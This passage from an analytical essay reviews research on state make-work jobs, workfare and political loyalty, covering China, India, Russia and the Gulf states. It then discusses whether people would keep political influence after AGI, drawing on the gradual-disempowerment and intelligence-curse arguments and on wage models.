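The result is also based on only about 4,100 observations of minority men, out of 224,000 in total. When Wen reassigned minority status at random, 6.7 percent of the trials produced a bigger effect on state hiring than the real data did, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. The figure for the fall in private jobs was about 24 percent, which is much weaker evidence. The survey did not record which minority people belonged to, and Wen thinks firms probably hired men from other groups as well as Uyghurs.

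Wen also estimates how much the state was in effect paying its firms to employ these men. State firms had about 46 other workers for every minority man, while private firms had about 62. If both kinds of firm used the same technology and hired whoever offered the best value, state firms were behaving as though minority men cost them 26 percent less than their wages:

1 − 45.95/62.17 = 0.26

A man with a wage *w* of 100 would produce output *v* worth about 74, so the subsidy *w* − *v* would be about 26. These jobs would then be make-work, although their useful output would cover most of the wage.

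Allowing for sampling error, the subsidy is between 20 and 32 percent, but the bigger uncertainty is about its cause. The calculation uses average staffing over the whole period, not the change after incidents in Xinjiang. The same gap would appear if private firms discriminated against minority men or if state firms did different work. Wen offers the figure only as a benchmark.

### Whether the hiring kept the peace

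Wen's study shows that state firms hired as they would if the government wanted to prevent unrest, but it cannot show that the hiring prevented any. The method depends on the feared unrest not breaking out in the counties Wen studied, since riots would have disrupted employment directly. The extra jobs may have kept those counties quiet, but the counties might have stayed quiet without them.

Wen offers some indirect evidence that providing jobs reduces unrest. Between 1993 and 2000, provinces where more people worked for the state had fewer protests. But a province with healthy state firms would have had both more state jobs and fewer unpaid workers with a reason to protest. Wen also points to the unrest that followed the mass layoffs. In a 1999 survey, 23.8 percent of laid-off state workers said they had taken part in collective action. This shows that losing a job can provoke people who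 have built their lives around it, but giving a job to someone who never had one may do much less to calm them.

If the hiring did calm people, having an income and something to do were probably not the main reasons. Total employment barely changed, so most of the men who got state jobs would probably have had private ones otherwise. The remaining explanations are slightly higher pay, the fear of losing a state job, supervision and loyalty. Wen argues that a job is easier for the government to monitor than a grant, because a manager can see who turns up. In one survey in Liaoning province, 80 percent of people receiving unemployment insurance had other income that should have disqualified them.

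The government also raised relief payments to minority men after incidents in Xinjiang, mainly for those without work, although the sums were tiny. The extra hiring faded over about three years, so whether a man in Gansu got a job could depend on whether there had been a recent bombing in Xinjiang, even though he had nothing to do with it. In later years, the government relied much more on surveillance and mass imprisonment in Xinjiang.

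State firms also hired more people when demand for exports fell and after floods, while private firms cut jobs. Wen takes this as a sign that state firms have a general stabilizing role. It may equally reflect a wish to help people in trouble, or that state managers faced less pressure to cut costs than private ones did.

### Jobs, crime and rebellion

India's rural employment guarantee allows a more direct test of whether jobs reduce violence. The government introduced it in three phases between 2006 and 2008, while Maoist insurgents were active in many poor districts. *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (Fetzer, 2020) finds that before the program, poor monsoons lowered rural incomes and led to more violence. Once people could turn to the program for work, the link between rainfall and violence largely disappeared, and violence stayed lower.

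This fits the income explanation well, because the program had its largest effect when poor rains had cut what people could earn elsewhere. It does not show that requiring work in exchange for the money was necessary, since an insurance payment after each bad monsoon might have had the same effect.

Khanna and Zimmermann (2017) found a less encouraging result in *Guns and Butter?*. The government had used a poverty ranking to decide which districts would get the program first, so they compared districts just above and just below the cutoff. In the short run, violence rose where the program had started. Police attacked insurgents more often, and insurgents attacked more civilians. One possible explanation is that villagers who valued the program gave the police more information, and insurgents then took revenge on suspected informers.

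The two findings are compatible, since Khanna and Zimmermann studied the period just after the program began, and Fetzer studied how violence responded to rainfall over several years. But if information from villagers eventually weakened the insurgency, the jobs reduced violence partly by leading villagers to help the police, at considerable risk to themselves. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2017), in *(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, found that the program reduced violence mainly in states that were able to run it properly, so a right to work is unlikely to reduce unrest where officials do not honor it.

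American relief in the 1930s seems to have reduced crime. *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (Fishback, Johnson and Kantor, 2010) estimates, from data on 81 large cities between 1930 and 1940, that a 10 percent increase in relief spending lowered property crime by about 1.5 percent. Work relief may have reduced crime more than direct relief because it left people with less free time. However, cities in deeper trouble tended to get more relief, which makes relief look less effective than it was, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

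The strongest evidence on fighting comes from an experiment in Liberia. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports on 1,123 men, many of them former fighters, who lived by illegal mining and similar activities. Some, chosen at random, were offered several months of farm training, with counseling and supplies to start farming. Just over a year later, the men who took part spent about 20 percent less time on illicit work. They were also about a quarter less likely to be involved with recruiters for a war in neighboring Ivory Coast, although their incomes had risen by only about $12 a month.

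A supply problem then created an accidental test of the "something to lose" explanation. Some men did not get their farm supplies and expected a cash payment later. They cut back on illicit and mercenary activity more than anyone else. This comparison was not part of the original random draw, so it is less secure than the main result. But it suggests that a credible promise of future money can keep people out of trouble without a job. (The program also trained men to farm for themselves, which is quite different from putting them on a payroll.)

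*Summer Jobs Reduce Violence among Disadvantaged Youth* (Heller, 2014) reports a trial among 1,634 teenagers in Chicago. Teenagers offered an eight-week summer job had 43 percent fewer arrests for violent crime over the next 16 months. Most of the decline came after the jobs had ended, so supervision and occupied time do not explain it. The teenagers may have learned to handle conflict better.

Organized protest differs from theft, teenage violence and mercenary work, however, because many protesters already have jobs. Slightly better pay from farming may keep a mercenary at home, but Kuwait's public employees went on strike for higher pay in 2011 even though their jobs were secure.

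### Work compared with the same money

Researchers can more easily test whether work itself improves people's lives. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees had no legal right to work. In the sample, 78 percent showed signs of depression. For eight weeks, some participants were employed to walk around their part of the camp four times a day and record what their neighbors were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week. A second group got the same money for answering a short weekly survey, and a control group got 50 taka.

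On an index that combined depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures, the workers improved by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The cash group improved by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Workers were also ten percentage points less likely than the control group to be depressed. At the end, the researchers offered them another week of work for no pay, and most would have turned down 200 taka, about $2.50, to do it. (Hussam and colleagues give the share as 66 percent in their abstract, but their detailed results put it at 55 percent.)

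The researchers could not identify exactly why work helped. Men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash did not and may have felt less valuable. Women seemed to benefit from both work and cash. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts or a certificate that might help them find another job made no difference. Workers felt worse as more days passed since their last shift, which suggests that doing the work mattered, not just having a job title.

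The job guarantee in Marienthal, Austria, offered longer and better-paid work. The town was already known for a 1933 study of its people after the local factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to everyone there who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned the first 62 participants to start at once or four months later. In February 2021, when only the first group had begun work, its members earned about 1,280 euros a month, compared with 888 euros for the others. They also reported greater well-being and more social recognition.

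Anxiety, depression and trust did not change significantly, but only about 20 people in each group answered those questions, so the Austrian study could easily have missed moderate effects. It also had no group that received an extra 392 euros a month without a job, so unlike the Rohingya experiment, it cannot separate the value of working from the value of the money.

Improving people's well-being might not make them less likely to protest. Kasy and Lehner note that research during the Great Depression generally found that unemployment made people apathetic rather than radical. In the Rohingya camps, people with jobs felt more in control of their lives and took more risks in a betting game. Those changes were good for them but might also make someone more willing to join a march, so a government that only wanted to avoid unrest might do better by leaving people in despair.

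### When people know the work is useless

Neither experiment used work that participants could recognize as make-work. The refugees heard that aid organizations would use their records to improve services. In Marienthal, people restored furniture, looked after public gardens and refurbished the local museum, and the organizers tried to make the jobs meaningful.

In *Workfare, Wellbeing and Consumption*, Bhanot, Han and Jang (2018) recruited 432 poor residents of Nairobi to come to a center for an hour a day over ten weekdays. Some separated rice from lentils to earn shopping vouchers, while others sat and waited for the same vouchers. The workers reported greater well-being, though Bhanot and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of the difference. The result may not apply to a real grant, which would let people spend the hour as they liked.

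People also seem to need a reason for what they do, even a poor one. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010), students chose between waiting idly and walking to a more distant place to hand in a form. Most chose to wait unless they had a small excuse to walk, but those who walked were happier.

In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid students to build Lego figures, with the payment falling for each additional one. Students built nearly 11 figures on average when the finished ones stayed on the desk, but only about 7 when the experimenter took each one apart in front of them. The experiment lasted minutes and measured effort, not happiness or anger, but it suggests that people find obviously useless work less appealing even when the pay is the same.

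A large make-work program might avoid this problem if its workers did not see their jobs as useless. Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which 94 percent of workers in occupations that sociologists had described as useless or alienating considered their work meaningful. The family's view of the job may also matter more than the task itself. If a man feels better because his wife and children see him leave for work, the benefit could last as long as they believe in the job or most of their neighbors have similar jobs.

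Nobody seems to have run the most informative experiment, which would give one group a useful job, give a second the same job but tell them their work would be thrown away, and pay a third the same wage to stay at home. It would also need to last for years, because refugees with empty days in a camp welcome eight weeks of counting neighbors but might not welcome twenty years of it.

### Whether unrest brings more relief

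In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that unrest also affects relief, because governments expand it when mass unemployment leads to disorder and cut it back once order returns. In their account, governments treat the few people who stay on relief so harshly that everyone else will accept badly paid work to avoid joining them.

If this is right, the better a program calms people, the sooner the government will feel able to cut it. Relief workers who stay peaceful out of gratitude may therefore lose more than those who keep making trouble.

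Piven and Cloward's main examples were the relief programs of the 1930s and the growth of American welfare in the 1960s. The number of families on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which gave cash mainly to single mothers, more than doubled between 1960 and 1969, a period of riots in many Black neighborhoods. But *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?* (Albritton, 1979) argued that changes in federal policy explained the growth better than the riots did.

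The second half of the theory is harder to test. Unemployment usually falls as order returns, so a government may cut relief simply because fewer people need it. The end of the WPA during a wartime labor shortage is one example. AFDC rolls also kept growing into the 1970s, after the riots had stopped, while inflation gradually reduced what the payments could buy.

Richard Fording tested the first half by comparing American states over time, which let him account for national changes that affected them all. In *The Conditional Effect of Violence as a Political Tactic* (1997), he found that Black insurgency, mostly riots, led states to expand AFDC, but that the effect depended on whether Black residents had effective access to the vote. In *The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (2001), he also looked at imprisonment, since a state can try to restore order by imprisoning people as well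 as by paying them. He concluded that the results fitted the view of relief as a means of social control better than rival views.

Fording's condition fits Piven's observation that fear of sympathetic voters can keep elites from calling in troops. A governor can see from a riot that people are angry, and risks losing votes by responding only with police. But AFDC paid cash, so these tests show that unrest can win money but not whether it can win jobs.

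Protesters can also win concessions from a ruler they cannot vote out, as Omanis did in 2011 when their sultan promised jobs. But the sultan had reason to fear being overthrown, whereas an American governor in the 1960s had little reason to fear anything worse from a riot than losing the next election.

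## How depending on the state for a job affects votes and protest

A government employee who stays away from a protest may be afraid of losing her job. She may also be grateful to the government that hired her, or she may have applied for the job because she already supported that government.

Fear of losing a state job affects people's behavior only if the government can find out what they did, so a frightened employee might still vote for the opposition in a secret ballot. Gratitude would affect her vote even in private. A third possibility is self-selection, meaning the government's supporters are more likely to seek state jobs. If that explains the whole political difference between state and private employees, giving everyone else state jobs would not change their politics.

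### State employees in post-communist autocracies

Bryn Rosenfeld argues that whether a growing middle class pushes for democracy, as political scientists long expected, depends on who employs it. *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy* (Rosenfeld, 2020) used surveys from 27 post-communist countries that recorded people's employment histories. Under autocracy, careers in the state sector reduced support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals.

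A work history is better evidence than a current job, because an engineer who left a ministry last month would count as a private employee if only current jobs were considered. But work histories cannot fully rule out self-selection, since a committed democrat may refuse to work for an autocrat.

Rosenfeld also studied who joined the Moscow demonstrations that followed Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, which many Russians believed the authorities had rigged. An ordinary survey would have found too few protesters to analyze, so *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (Rosenfeld 2017) borrowed the case-control method from epidemiology. That method compares people who have a disease with people who don't, and Rosenfeld applied it with protesters in place of patients. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, had interviewed people at four demonstrations between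 late 2011 and early 2013, and Rosenfeld notes that police cordons gave each site a clear boundary.

Suppose that 40 percent of a city's professionals work for the state, but only 25 percent of the professionals at a rally do. Dividing each group's share of the rally by its share of the city gives 0.625 for state professionals and 1.25 for private ones, so state professionals were half as likely to attend. (These numbers are invented.)

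Rosenfeld found that state-sector professionals were significantly less likely to protest than private-sector professionals, even after accounting for ideology. If the two groups had protested at the same rate, another 90,000 people would have joined the protests. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it remains among people with similar views. Rosenfeld points instead to people's resources and to selective incentives, meaning rewards and penalties that depend on what each person does.

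Other Russian figures suggest that state and private employees want much the same things from the state. The Conversation (2019) reported survey results in which 68 percent of state employees and 69 percent of private employees favored strengthening the state's power over the economy and politics. Moral censorship of the media was supported by 66 and 63 percent, respectively. Trust in the president differed more, at 73 and 64 percent. None of the questions was directly about free elections, so the figures do not contradict Rosenfeld's 27-country study. But they make it more plausible that state employees stayed at home partly because protesting was riskier for them.

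### Employers who get workers to the polls

Rulers who hold elections also need people to vote, and employers can help with this. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi commissioned two surveys around the same 2011 election for *Political Machines at Work*. One covered senior managers at 922 firms in 15 regional capitals. In 24 percent of the firms, management had allowed some political activity at work, such as endorsing a party or handing out campaign material.

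The other survey covered 1,600 Russians across the country. Of those with jobs, 25 percent said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted:

| Type of employer | Employees whose employer tried to influence their turnout |
|---|---|
| Federal government | 37% |
| Regional and local government | 32% |
| State enterprise | 30% |
| Military and police | 28% |
| Private enterprise | 22% |
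| Nongovernmental organization | 11% |

State employees were more exposed to this pressure, but private employees faced it too. Only 11 percent of workers said their employer had tried to influence which party they chose. Employers can check whether someone voted more easily than they can check how that person voted. At one polling station, staff from an energy company noted which of their colleagues came in. Workers at a mining company in the Murmansk region reportedly had to vote at work with absentee ballots or face dismissal.

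People may not admit to a pollster that their job depends on voting, so Frye and colleagues also ran a list experiment. They showed one randomly chosen group a list of three things, including their performance at work and the state of the Russian economy, and asked how many would affect their job security, benefits or income in 2012. A second group saw the same list with a fourth item, their decision to vote in the 2011 election. Nobody had to say which items they counted. The first group counted 1.76 items on average and the second counted 1.91, which suggests that about 15 percent of people counted the fourth item.

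The estimate is imprecise. Its reported significance level implies a plausible range of roughly 3 to 27 percent. Some respondents may also have meant that the election would affect the economy, not that their boss would punish them for staying home.

Larger firms were more likely to mobilize their workers, although keeping track of 5,000 voters is harder than keeping track of 50. Frye and colleagues suggest that larger firms spend less per worker, since taking an extra passenger on a bus to the polls costs almost nothing. Mobilization was also more common in state-owned firms, firms that sold to the state, and firms in industry and mining, which cannot move a factory or a mine out of an official's reach. Managers who supported the ruling party mobilized workers more, as did firms that provided benefits such as housing or health care, which workers would lose along with the job. The evidence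 on whether high local unemployment mattered was mixed.

In this account, the ruler bargains with the employer. The ruler offers contracts and subsidies or threatens inspections, and the employer delivers votes. A large firm may be able to demand something in return, but the benefit goes to the firm rather than its workers, much as Russian governors received the federal money that strikes by unpaid teachers had brought in.

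*Workplace Politics*, a later book by the same three political scientists, draws on surveys in eight countries and finds that workplace mobilization is common but unpopular with many voters, so a ruler who uses it also risks losing support. It happens in democracies too. Hertel-Fernandez found in a 2015 survey that 13 percent of American employees had heard from their employer about particular issues or candidates, but American workers who ignore such messages have more legal protection than Russian workers do.

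### Telling fear, gratitude and self-selection apart

A simple comparison of state and private employees can't separate the three explanations. The cleanest way to remove self-selection would be to compare applicants who won and lost a lottery for government jobs. Both groups wanted the job, so a later difference in their politics would come from having it.

The lottery would not separate the effects of fear from those of gratitude. Researchers could do so by giving some of the winners tenure, since tenured clerks have less to fear but just as much to be grateful for. They could also compare public behavior with secret voting. If state employees avoid demonstrations but vote like everyone else, fear is the more likely cause. Researchers could also follow people who lose state jobs involuntarily, for instance when a government closes an office. Their fear of dismissal should end at once, though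 resentment might replace any gratitude.

*Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi 2019) came closer to isolating the effect of having a boss. Its survey experiments in Russia and Venezuela varied who was asking people to vote, and voters responded more strongly to appeals from an employer than from a party organizer. Since similar people heard each version, self-selection cannot explain the difference. Frye and colleagues attribute it to employers' control over jobs and their contact with workers through social networks at work. But the voters were reacting to a described situation, and may behave differently when a real supervisor asks them in person.

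### Relief jobs, motorways and loyalty

Some of the best evidence that government aid makes people grateful to the state comes from Roosevelt's relief programs. Caprettini and Voth (2022), in *New Deal, New Patriots*, compared federal spending in American counties during the 1930s with what people there did in the Second World War. Counties that had received more money bought more war bonds, supplied more volunteers and won more medals. A county three-quarters of the way up the spending ranking supplied between 6 and 15 more volunteers than one a quarter of the way up, and the median county supplied 176.

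Among 12 million men whose military records were matched to the 1940 census, those who had worked for the WPA were more likely to volunteer. Fear of dismissal cannot easily explain this, because a man who joined the army gave up his relief job anyway.

Relief work could be linked to enlistment simply because a man on relief wages gave up less by enlisting than a man with a good factory job did. Caprettini and Voth address this kind of problem by looking at farm aid that depended on droughts or on whether the local member of Congress sat on the agriculture committee, neither of which a farmer could control. This aid still led to more bond buying, volunteering and medals. But farm aid made up only about 12 percent of New Deal spending and was not a job, so the case that relief work itself made people more patriotic is weaker.

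The effect was no stronger where Roosevelt was popular, so the loyalty seems to have gone to the country rather than to the president who provided the money. Farm laborers also volunteered markedly less in areas where farm aid was high, because the program had put many of them out of work. People may be less willing to fight for a government that has taken away their livelihoods, which gives them some leverage, but only if the government needs soldiers.

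Public works can also win support from people who never get a job on them. In *Highway to Hitler*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) studied the German motorways, where large-scale construction began after the November 1933 election. Between that election and the Nazi government's August 1934 referendum on making Hitler both chancellor and president, opposition to the regime fell more in places near the new roads. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that construction won over 8 to 17 percent of local voters who had previously opposed the Nazis.

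The government might have chosen routes through areas where its support was already growing. To check, Voigtländer and Voth calculated the cheapest routes between the cities the network connected, given the hills and rivers, and used these to predict where the roads would go. The results were similar.

Jobs do not seem to explain the motorways' effect on voting. Only 59,000 men were working on them in August 1934, and unemployment fell about as fast in cities far from the roads as in those nearby. Stretches that officials had approved but not started had much the same effect as stretches under construction. The effect was strong where people could receive the Nazi regime's radio propaganda, which presented the roads as proof of economic recovery, and negligible elsewhere.

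The votes were not free, and Voigtländer and Voth accept that the roads may have persuaded some people that opposition was pointless or dangerous. Whether the roads won people over or intimidated them, the government gained far more supporters than it employed. If a project wins support mainly through publicity, employing people on it adds little, and the government could replace most of them with machines without losing much support, as long as the road still got built.

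### What surveys of Gulf citizens found

State pay should have its strongest effect in the Gulf. Rentier-state theorists of the 1980s predicted a "rentier mentality", in which people who live on state patronage see little connection between effort and reward and take no interest in politics.

*The rentier mentality, 30 years on* (Hertog, 2020) tested this theory with surveys from across the region, including a previously unpublished survey of Saudis' attitudes to work. Many citizens made the choices in their own lives that the theory predicts, but an unusually large share said they favored hard work, competition and a small state. Interest in politics was unusually high, but so were loyalty to the government and confidence in it.

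The theory may therefore still be right about whether people take political action, even though it was wrong about their interest in politics. People can follow politics closely and do nothing, especially where they have few lawful ways to take part, as in Kuwait since the emir suspended its parliament. Hertog suggests that Gulf governments have used education and other campaigns to encourage patriotic and pro-business beliefs. If so, salaries are not the only source of loyalty.

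Views of the government also differ by type of state job. In April and May 2018, the political scientist Nimah Mazaheri and colleagues surveyed about 600 Saudis and 560 Emiratis. Khan reports in *Seminar Summary — Not All Jobs Are Created Equal* that ministry employees rated the government's performance more highly than citizens outside the public sector did. Other state employees took a more negative view.

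If fear were guiding people's answers, the other state employees should have been just as careful. Gratitude is a better explanation, because ministry posts bring more prestige, security and chances of promotion. But ministry staff are also more likely to be older, wealthier, better educated and male, and such people might be more satisfied with the government anyway. Mazaheri adds that state employees outside the ministries, such as those in the courts, see more of the state's waste and corruption. A government that creates thousands of dull junior posts may therefore expose more employees to its waste.

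The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Mazaheri's later book on oil and politics questions whether people in these countries felt safe enough to answer surveys honestly. That doubt is reasonable for high ratings but matters less for unfavorable answers, which people had little reason to invent.

Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, interviewed 812 Qatari citizens by telephone in early 2016, when oil prices were very low. They asked people to choose between packages of two randomly selected benefits, so that nobody had to criticize a policy directly. Including free education made people 13 percentage points more likely to choose a package, free health care 9 points, and free water and electricity 8 points. Government job opportunities made them only 4 points more likely to choose it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

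Gengler and colleagues explain this by access. Every citizen can use a school, but a good government post may depend on connections. A second survey in 2017 complicates the picture. It asked 788 Qataris for the most acceptable way to close a budget deficit:

| Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| A new tax on goods and services | 30.4% |
| Lower allowances for citizens | 23.4% |
| Charges for water and electricity | 12.2% |
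| Lower salaries for Qataris in public jobs | 6.8% |
| None of these | 27.2% |

Cutting public salaries was the least popular choice by a wide margin. People may care much more about a salary that they or a relative already receive than about the chance of a government job that might go to somebody else. This matches how Gulf governments have protected existing employees at the expense of young jobseekers.

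More than a quarter of respondents rejected every cut, even though the interviewers never offered "none of these" as an option. Older people were more likely to do this, and among those aged 27 to 50, people with below-average incomes were too. In the earlier experiment, Qataris also gave very low priority to foreign-crisis spending, which the ruling family controls. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that citizens leave decisions about public money to their rulers in exchange for an income.

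Citizens who stay quiet may have reasons other than their pay. A Carnegie Endowment (2016) analysis of Gulf surveys found that people who worried more about security would accept weaker economic performance in return for stability. A war in a neighboring country may increase their support for the government more than a raise would. Earlier research by Gengler found that sectarian identity shaped political views in Bahrain more than personal finances did.

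### Public employees in democracies

State employees in established democracies are usually politically active. In the United States, they vote more often than private-sector employees. Age and education explain part of the gap, but state employees also have an unusual stake in elections because they help choose their employer. About a third of American public employees belong to unions, compared with about 6 percent of private-sector workers.

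A secret ballot protects workers from a supervisor who wants to know how they voted. Frye and colleagues cite research by Baland and Robinson on Chile, where landlords delivered their tenants' votes to conservative parties until the secret ballot made those votes harder to check. Workers also have to believe that the ballot is secret. After Russia's presidential election of March 2012, 33 percent of workers thought their employer could find out how they had voted.

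Demonstrations are public, so employees who join them need protection from dismissal. In early 2011 Wisconsin's governor, Scott Walker, proposed ending most collective bargaining for teachers and many other public employees. They and their supporters filled the state capitol for weeks, in crowds that reached tens of thousands. Tenure and civil service rules made it hard to fire employees for opposing the governor, and their unions could organize them without his permission.

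The legislature still passed the law that March, and Walker survived a recall election the following year. Union membership then fell steeply, which left public employees less able to fight the next proposal.

Legal protection also has limits when employees strike. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally. Supervisors, military controllers and nonstriking controllers kept planes flying.

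West Virginia's teachers had no legal right to strike in 2018, but about 20,000 of them walked out, and schools closed in every county for nine days. The state already had hundreds of teaching posts it could not fill, so mass dismissals would have left classes without teachers. The legislature agreed to a 5 percent raise for teachers and other state employees, including any whose work the state could have done without.

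## Whether make-work would keep people influential after AGI

West Virginia's striking teachers won a raise for themselves and other state employees because schools could not open without teachers. With AGI, the state could have kept classes running through the strike, and it would have needed the other employees even less. Governments and firms might keep employing people anyway. These employees would have an income, but it is much less clear that they would have any influence over their employers.

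### Why governments and markets serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that people would lose their influence. Economies and governments currently do much of what people want. People bring this about deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because almost nothing runs without them. For example, firms sell coffee to workers because other firms have paid those workers. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent.

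Governments depend on people too. A government funded by workers' taxes benefits when workers are healthy and educated, because they earn more. It also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, so it cannot treat their families too badly. Some soldiers and police will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

AI could end governments' dependence on people's taxes and work. AI companies could pay most of the taxes, drones could patrol the streets, and software could decide who gets a permit or a prison sentence. Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps human managers may lose business to one whose AI systems decide faster, and a government with a human army may fear a neighbor with an automated one. People could still vote and complain, but officials would lose less by ignoring them.

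Research on why rulers extended the vote supports part of this argument. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews this research and reports that most European laws granting universal suffrage came around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and taxes to pay for them. Industrial employers had also come to need educated workers. But this explains only why people got the vote, and they might keep it for other reasons.

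Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of the loss of influence. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are now, through shares or government payments, but have little say in what the economy produces or the state does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and raw materials.

Redistribution could prevent poverty, but it would make people more dependent on the state at a time when the state needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the government economic leverage over its citizens. A government that paid people through make-work would have the same leverage, and it would also have supervisors watching them.

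### The comparison with oil states

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a similar problem and names it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect, and unlike oil, AI will not run out. They argue that parents may always want human teachers, but the government will have no reason to pay for them.

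One proposal is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A government that drew 75 percent of its revenue from AI companies would depend on them as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

Gulf states pay their citizens well while hardly needing their work, but give them little say in how the state is run. Other oil states pay their citizens almost nothing. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality was still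 109 per thousand in 2010.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oil-rich rulers would rather keep the money, but they build welfare states when they believe their people might overthrow them. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in Dhofar when he began expanding public services.

If this explanation is right, AI could remove the threat that made Gulf rulers generous, so the Gulf is a less reassuring model for life after AGI than its salaries suggest. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who has bought off his people can always return to repression. That is possible, but the Gulf monarchies have kept paying their existing employees for decades after the original threats passed, so custom seems to constrain rulers somewhat even where citizens have few ways to enforce it.

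Norway is the main counterexample to the resource curse. It stayed democratic after finding oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns that other countries may not be able to copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which they also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

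A country that is already democratic when AGI arrives therefore has a better chance of keeping its people influential than one that would have to democratize afterward. But Norway is not a full test of whether democracy lasts when the state doesn't need its people. Most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegian nurses, soldiers and engineers. Kuwait depended far more on oil, and buyers kept paying for that oil after the emir suspended parliament in 2024.

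### Wages after AGI

AGI might not put people out of work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work, but computing power is limited, so it has a price. A person who does a task frees computing power for something else, and an employer will pay for that saving.

The simplest version of the model has only one kind of worker, and AI does some of every task:

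*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

Here *Y* is total output, *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the number of workers. Replacing one worker takes *c* units of computing power, and each unit produces output worth *A*. A worker's wage is then *Ac*, the value of the computing power that the worker saves. An employer wouldn't pay more, since AI could do the job for that price.

Labor's share of income is *cH*/(*Q* + *cH*), which shrinks toward zero as computing power (*Q*) grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If replacing one worker takes 10^17 operations a second (*c*) and there are 5 billion workers (*H*), replacing all of them would take 5 × 10^26. Labor's share would be about 1 percent once the world's computers could perform a hundred times that many. That would take about 50 million times the computing power Restrepo gives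 for today's economy, though far less if AI systems can do the work more efficiently than brains.

Some jobs might remain entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to grow, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and live performance, which need not. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may never be worth automating. Wages for that work are still limited, because if musicians became expensive enough, automating music would become worthwhile.

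In Restrepo's model, total wages are at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that workers could otherwise set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to. They may be unable to do this if they also need land or energy that AI-run firms can outbid them for, although AI might make energy more plentiful. Individual workers' wages could also fall a great deal when AI learns to do the last task in which their skills were scarce.

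These jobs are not make-work, because each worker saves the employer as much as they are paid. But the workers have almost no leverage, even as a group. Before AGI, production requires both people and machines. In a standard economic model where labor receives 60 percent of income, output falls by about 34 percent if half the workers stop, and to nothing if all of them do. After AGI, output is the sum of what people and computers each produce, and Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed". If labor's share is 1 percent, output falls by half a percent when half the workers stop and by 1 percent when all of them do.

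After AGI, a job becomes make-work when it pays more than the cost of the computing power it saves. A tax inspector might earn 100 a day for exactly the work she did before AGI. If an AI system could do that work for 2, employing her would save the government only 2 a day. The other 98 would be a subsidy, even though every tax return still needs checking.

### What might keep the payments going

In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes three views of what sustains redistribution. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy exist because workers could strike or revolt, so both will end once neither threat works. On the "deep utopia" view, people share willingly when there is plenty. Leicht prefers the "thick veneer" view, in which laws and habits would sustain redistribution for some time after full automation, but would then decay, and nobody could restore them.

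Leicht also remarks that some AI developers imagine future human jobs as something close to "a feel-good channel for welfare payments". Such jobs would be make-work, and on the thin veneer view they would be no safer than a grant. Spending the wages would not give people leverage either, because a government could stop paying the wages and leave the money with the owners of AI companies, who would buy other things with it.

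The best-known optimistic reply is *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Barnett and colleagues accept that wages may collapse but expect most people to become much richer. Social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now, and much of it goes to people who do little paid work, such as pensioners and disabled people. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the rich could stop redistribution, they would have done so already. Many families also own houses or pension funds, which would gain value as the economy grew.

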